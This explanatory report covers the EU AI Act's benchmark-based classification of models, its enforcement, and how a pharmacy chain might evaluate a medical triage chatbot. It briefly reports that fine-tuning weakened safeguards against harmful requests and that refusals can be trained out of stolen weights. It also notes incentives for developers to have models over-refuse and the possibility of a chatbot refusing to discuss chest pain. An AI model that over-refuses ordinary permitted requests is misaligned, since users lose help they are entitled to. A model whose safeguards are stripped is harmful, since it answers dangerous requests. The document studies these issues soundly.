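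All models would first take the general capability tests, along with inexpensive tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Models that scored below the capability threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no more testing. More capable models, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

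The proposal fits the evidence that general scores poorly predict particular strengths and weaknesses, but some of the tests it needs are much less developed than others. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly mature, and testing for manipulation and loss of control much less so. His example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which gives no information about whether a model would resist human control. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only a narrow problem or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

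AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, is closer to what the proposal needs. It covers 12 kinds of hazard and mixes public prompts with private ones to make it harder to game. Many models fail on more than 10% of its prompts. But the percentage alone couldn't serve as a legal threshold, because the failures behind a 10% rate could be rude remarks or instructions for a weapon.

Under the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a weak model with harmful tendencies might not be classified as posing one unless the Commission found its impact equivalent to that of the most capable models.

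Using both triggers would also give developers a reason to make models refuse more often, because refusals lower a capability score and improve a safety score. Someone who obtains the model's weights may still be able to train the refusals away. Vanschoren considers fixed tests insufficient and recommends that experts also try to break each model and that monitoring continue after its release. He also recommends updating the safety benchmarks every six months.

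### Enforcement since August 2026

As far as public documents show, the Commission had not adopted either proposal, or any other benchmark method for classification, by early December 2026. Article 51 allows it to supplement the benchmarks and change the computing threshold through delegated acts, which fill in or amend the details of a law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the computing threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July, but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10²⁵ operations.

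Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, which has also appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford to advise on matters including model testing.

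The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She didn't name the companies. The questions she described concern the conditions for good testing more than benchmark scores.

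On 27 November the AI Office announced an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators get long-term access, like an employee's, to a developer's internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should qualify, what evaluators should see and how far a developer may edit or delay their reports, so the plan is still at an early stage. Such access could help with problems that a published score does not show, such as a poor set-up or a discarded result.

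Access leaves some questions about a score unanswered. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and completes 54, this rule gives a score of 94% instead of 54%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one for a test of dangerous abilities, but another developer could choose differently. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices and require them to explain each choice.

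## Assessing the risk of a system built on a model

Suppose a European pharmacy chain wants a chatbot that asks customers about their symptoms and tells them whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The chain buys access to a model and builds the rest of the system, so it has to judge whether the chatbot could harm someone. At first, most of what it knows about the model comes from the developer.

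### What the developer has to disclose

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to give system builders enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This provision doesn't mention benchmark results, though they seem an obvious part of that information. The Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input formats and licence, the technical means of building it into a system, and the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. Builders therefore have a right to know what kind of data the developer tested the model on, but no explicit right to the scores.

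Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the documentation must contain. Only its second section, which applies to models with systemic risk, includes evaluation results and the criteria, metrics and methods behind them.

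Developers can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the Code of Practice, for this documentation. The form sets out who receives each item.

| Information | Authorities | System builders |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means of building the model into a system | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A figure for the AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range |
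| Subjects, regions and languages covered by the training data | Yes | No |
| Steps taken to detect bias in the training data | Yes | No |
| Benchmark results | No field | No field |

The Code covers evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. The missing information about languages and bias may matter just as much to the pharmacy chain, because some of its customers will describe their symptoms in Turkish or Polish.

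Annex XII is only a minimum, so a builder can still ask for more. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers that sign the Code promise to answer requests for further information about capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The builder must need the information to build its system or comply with the Act, and the developer can protect its trade secrets. The chain could reasonably ask for scores on medical questions in its customers' languages.

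Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. A builder that uses such a model may therefore receive no documentation. However, it can run any test it likes on its own copy, and the developer cannot change that copy without the builder's knowledge.

Leading developers publish many benchmark scores because good scores attract customers, but other information is much harder to get. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and added new companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The companies disclosed least about their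 training data, their computing, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Information about use and effects would be especially useful to a builder, since it could reveal how similar products had failed.

### What changes between the model and the system

A published score measures how the model performs with the tester's instructions and tools, and the chain will replace both. If the chain instructs the model to be brief and reassuring, the model may leave out a rare but dangerous explanation for a headache. The chain may also connect the model to a library of medical guidelines, which helps only if the guidelines are up to date. If the chatbot can also book appointments, it can act on a wrong answer as well as give one.

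Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a builder's own examples, can weaken the model's safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues put 330 harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers that were clearly harmful, as judged by GPT-4, rose from about 5% to about 32%. For the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from under 1% to about 16%. Newer models may be more robust, but a builder can't assume that a safety score from before fine-tuning still holds afterwards.

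According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a builder that fine-tunes a model legally becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. Article 53 therefore usually requires nobody to document the changed model.

Developers also update models after release. The Code requires them to update the documentation too, but a new version with better benchmark scores may still follow the chain's instructions less well than the old one did.

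### What happened when members of the public used the models

Users also affect the results, sometimes more than anything the builder does. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmark papers, also led a randomised trial of whether medical advice from models that do well on medical exams can help people without medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the trial in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

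Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

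| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Nearly half of the people in the control group, who had no assigned model, named a relevant condition, compared with about a third of those using a model. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing.

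People often left out details the models needed, and often failed to pick out the correct information in the replies. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations, compared with 95% when it was given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and people were hardly any better at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

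Choosing the right action matters more to the pharmacy chain than the fall from about 95% to about a third in identifying conditions. A customer who calls an ambulance in time doesn't need to know the name of the condition. The models alone chose the right action only 56% of the time on average, so perfect communication between people and models would have improved people's choices by only about 13 points. A builder would also have needed a model that was better at judging urgency.

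Medical benchmarks did not predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. Across scenarios, the models' scores and their users' success rates were largely uncorrelated, although ten scenarios per model could be too few to detect a modest correlation.

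Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. A builder that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would probably have overestimated how well it would work with real people.

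The participants weren't ill, the scenarios involved mostly common conditions, and the models are now more than two years old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will do better too. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's leaders, told the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. That comparison may make user testing sound slower and more expensive than it has to be. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and payments to participants, at £2.25 each, totalled about £3,000, excluding the doctors' time and other costs.

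### Errors over many steps

The chatbot may have to identify symptoms, ask follow-up questions, look up a guideline, check the customer's medicines and book an appointment. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

chance that every step succeeds = pⁿ

With a 95% success rate per step, a chatbot completes a twenty-step conversation without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. To complete 95% of these conversations without a mistake, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per step.

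Independence fails when the same cause affects many steps. Suppose all the failures occur in the same 5% of conversations, perhaps because those customers write in a language the model handles badly. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but 95% of whole conversations now succeed too. The formula also ignores recovery. If the chatbot corrects half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5% and its success rate over twenty steps rises to 60%.

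Running each task several times can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 leading models, with five runs of each task. According to the comment, if an agent always fails on the same tasks, a builder can send those tasks to a person, but if the failures change from run to run, the builder doesn't know which tasks to send. Most of the agents also couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong, so asking an agent whether it is sure would be a poor safeguard. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

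### Choosing a model for the chatbot

The chain's assessment should start with a list of possible harms. The chatbot could tell someone having a heart attack to rest, send healthy people to crowded emergency departments, recommend a medicine that reacts badly with another, or reveal a customer's health records. The chain then estimates how often each harm might occur and how serious it would be. For missed emergencies,

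expected number missed = conversations × share that are emergencies × share of emergencies missed

If the chatbot has 200,000 conversations a year, 1% of them are emergencies and it misses 5% of those, it will miss 100 emergencies a year. A benchmark score provides evidence only about the miss rate. Some of those 100 people would have stayed at home even without the chatbot, so the chain also needs to know what its customers do now.

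Model scores are most useful for making a shortlist.

| Model-level score | What it can settle | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | Which models lack basic medical knowledge | Whether customers will get and follow the right advice |
| Overall capability index | Which models are far behind the leaders | Which of two close rivals gives better medical advice |
| AA-Omniscience | Which models often state false facts instead of admitting they don't know | How often the chatbot will do so with its guideline library |
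| Agent benchmarks | Which models struggle to use software tools | Whether the chatbot will book the right appointment |
| AILuminate grade | Which models often give hazardous answers to single prompts | Whether the chatbot is useful, or safe in long conversations |

The chain can also use scores to decide what to test most heavily. If the best model on the shortlist often invents facts, the chain's own tests should include more questions about rare or non-existent medicines.

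#### What an AILuminate grade means

Most of AILuminate's grades depend on how a system's share of answers that violate the benchmark's safety standard compares with that of a reference system. Specialised models judge which answers are violations. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives the grading rules in the second column below. The third column assumes, for illustration, that 2% of the reference system's answers are violations.

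| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Under 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | Over 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Over 6% |

MLCommons regards "Good" as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot, given the current state of the art. One system with that grade can still have three times as many violations as another. The percentages also don't apply to the chain's 200,000 conversations, because the test prompts deliberately deal with hazards and most of the customers' questions don't.

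The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot could get a good grade and still refuse to discuss chest pain. Version 1.0 also excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, according to MLCommons. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* explains that testers can run it on a bare model or on a system with filters and other safeguards. The chain therefore needs to check which of these a published grade describes. MLCommons' rules require anyone who quotes an official grade to name the language, the benchmark version and the system tested, and to give the date they retrieved the result. A grade for English would be weak evidence about the chatbot's answers in Turkish.

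#### What a test report should contain

The chain can judge other scores against AI 800-2, the voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks that NIST published as a draft in January 2026. Its intended readers include organisations that deploy AI, as well as developers and outside testers. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends that testers give confidence intervals or standard errors and keep their claims within the scope of the benchmark. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also recommends documenting the test settings and considering results for individual items as well as averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

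According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the relevant settings for agents include the scaffold, the limits on tokens, time and cost, and the stopping conditions. The chain could use these details to check whether a model was tested under conditions like the chain's own.

The Princeton researchers want reports to also include how much results vary between runs, how rewording prompts affects them and how severe the failures are. Severity is especially important for a medical product, where a failure could be a misspelt clinic name or a missed heart attack.

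### Testing the finished chatbot

Once the chain has chosen a model and built the chatbot, it has to test the whole system on its own cases. Doctors can write the cases, with extra ones for the most serious harms. The cases should include the kind of vague and incomplete messages that customers really send. For the chain to be 95% confident that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of emergencies like those in the test, the chatbot has to handle about 300 emergency cases without a miss. A chatbot that missed exactly 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

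The chain also needs to test the chatbot with human users, which NIST (2025) calls field testing. Suppose the chain gives one scenario each to 390 people who use the chatbot and 390 who do what they normally would. If the chatbot raises the share of correct decisions from 43% to 53%, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The chain needs the second group because a result of 43% might otherwise look like a modest success, when people in the Oxford trial did about as well without a model.

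The results then help the chain set limits on what the chatbot may do. If it does badly with babies' symptoms, the chain can send all questions about babies to a nurse. It can also add a fixed rule, outside the model, that gives the emergency number to anyone who mentions chest pain. But if such rules sent people to hospital in 5% of the 198,000 conversations a year that aren't emergencies, they would cause 9,900 unnecessary visits. The chain could also have a pharmacist check the advice. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

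After release, doctors should review a sample of conversations, and the chain should ask some customers what they did next and what their illness turned out to be. Complaints alone would miss people who followed bad advice and went elsewhere for treatment. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release.

When the developer releases a new version of the model, the chain should run its own cases on both versions before switching. Suppose 12 cases that used to pass now fail, and 4 that used to fail now pass. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. That doesn't prove the new version is worse, but the doctors should read the 12 new failures before any customer uses it.
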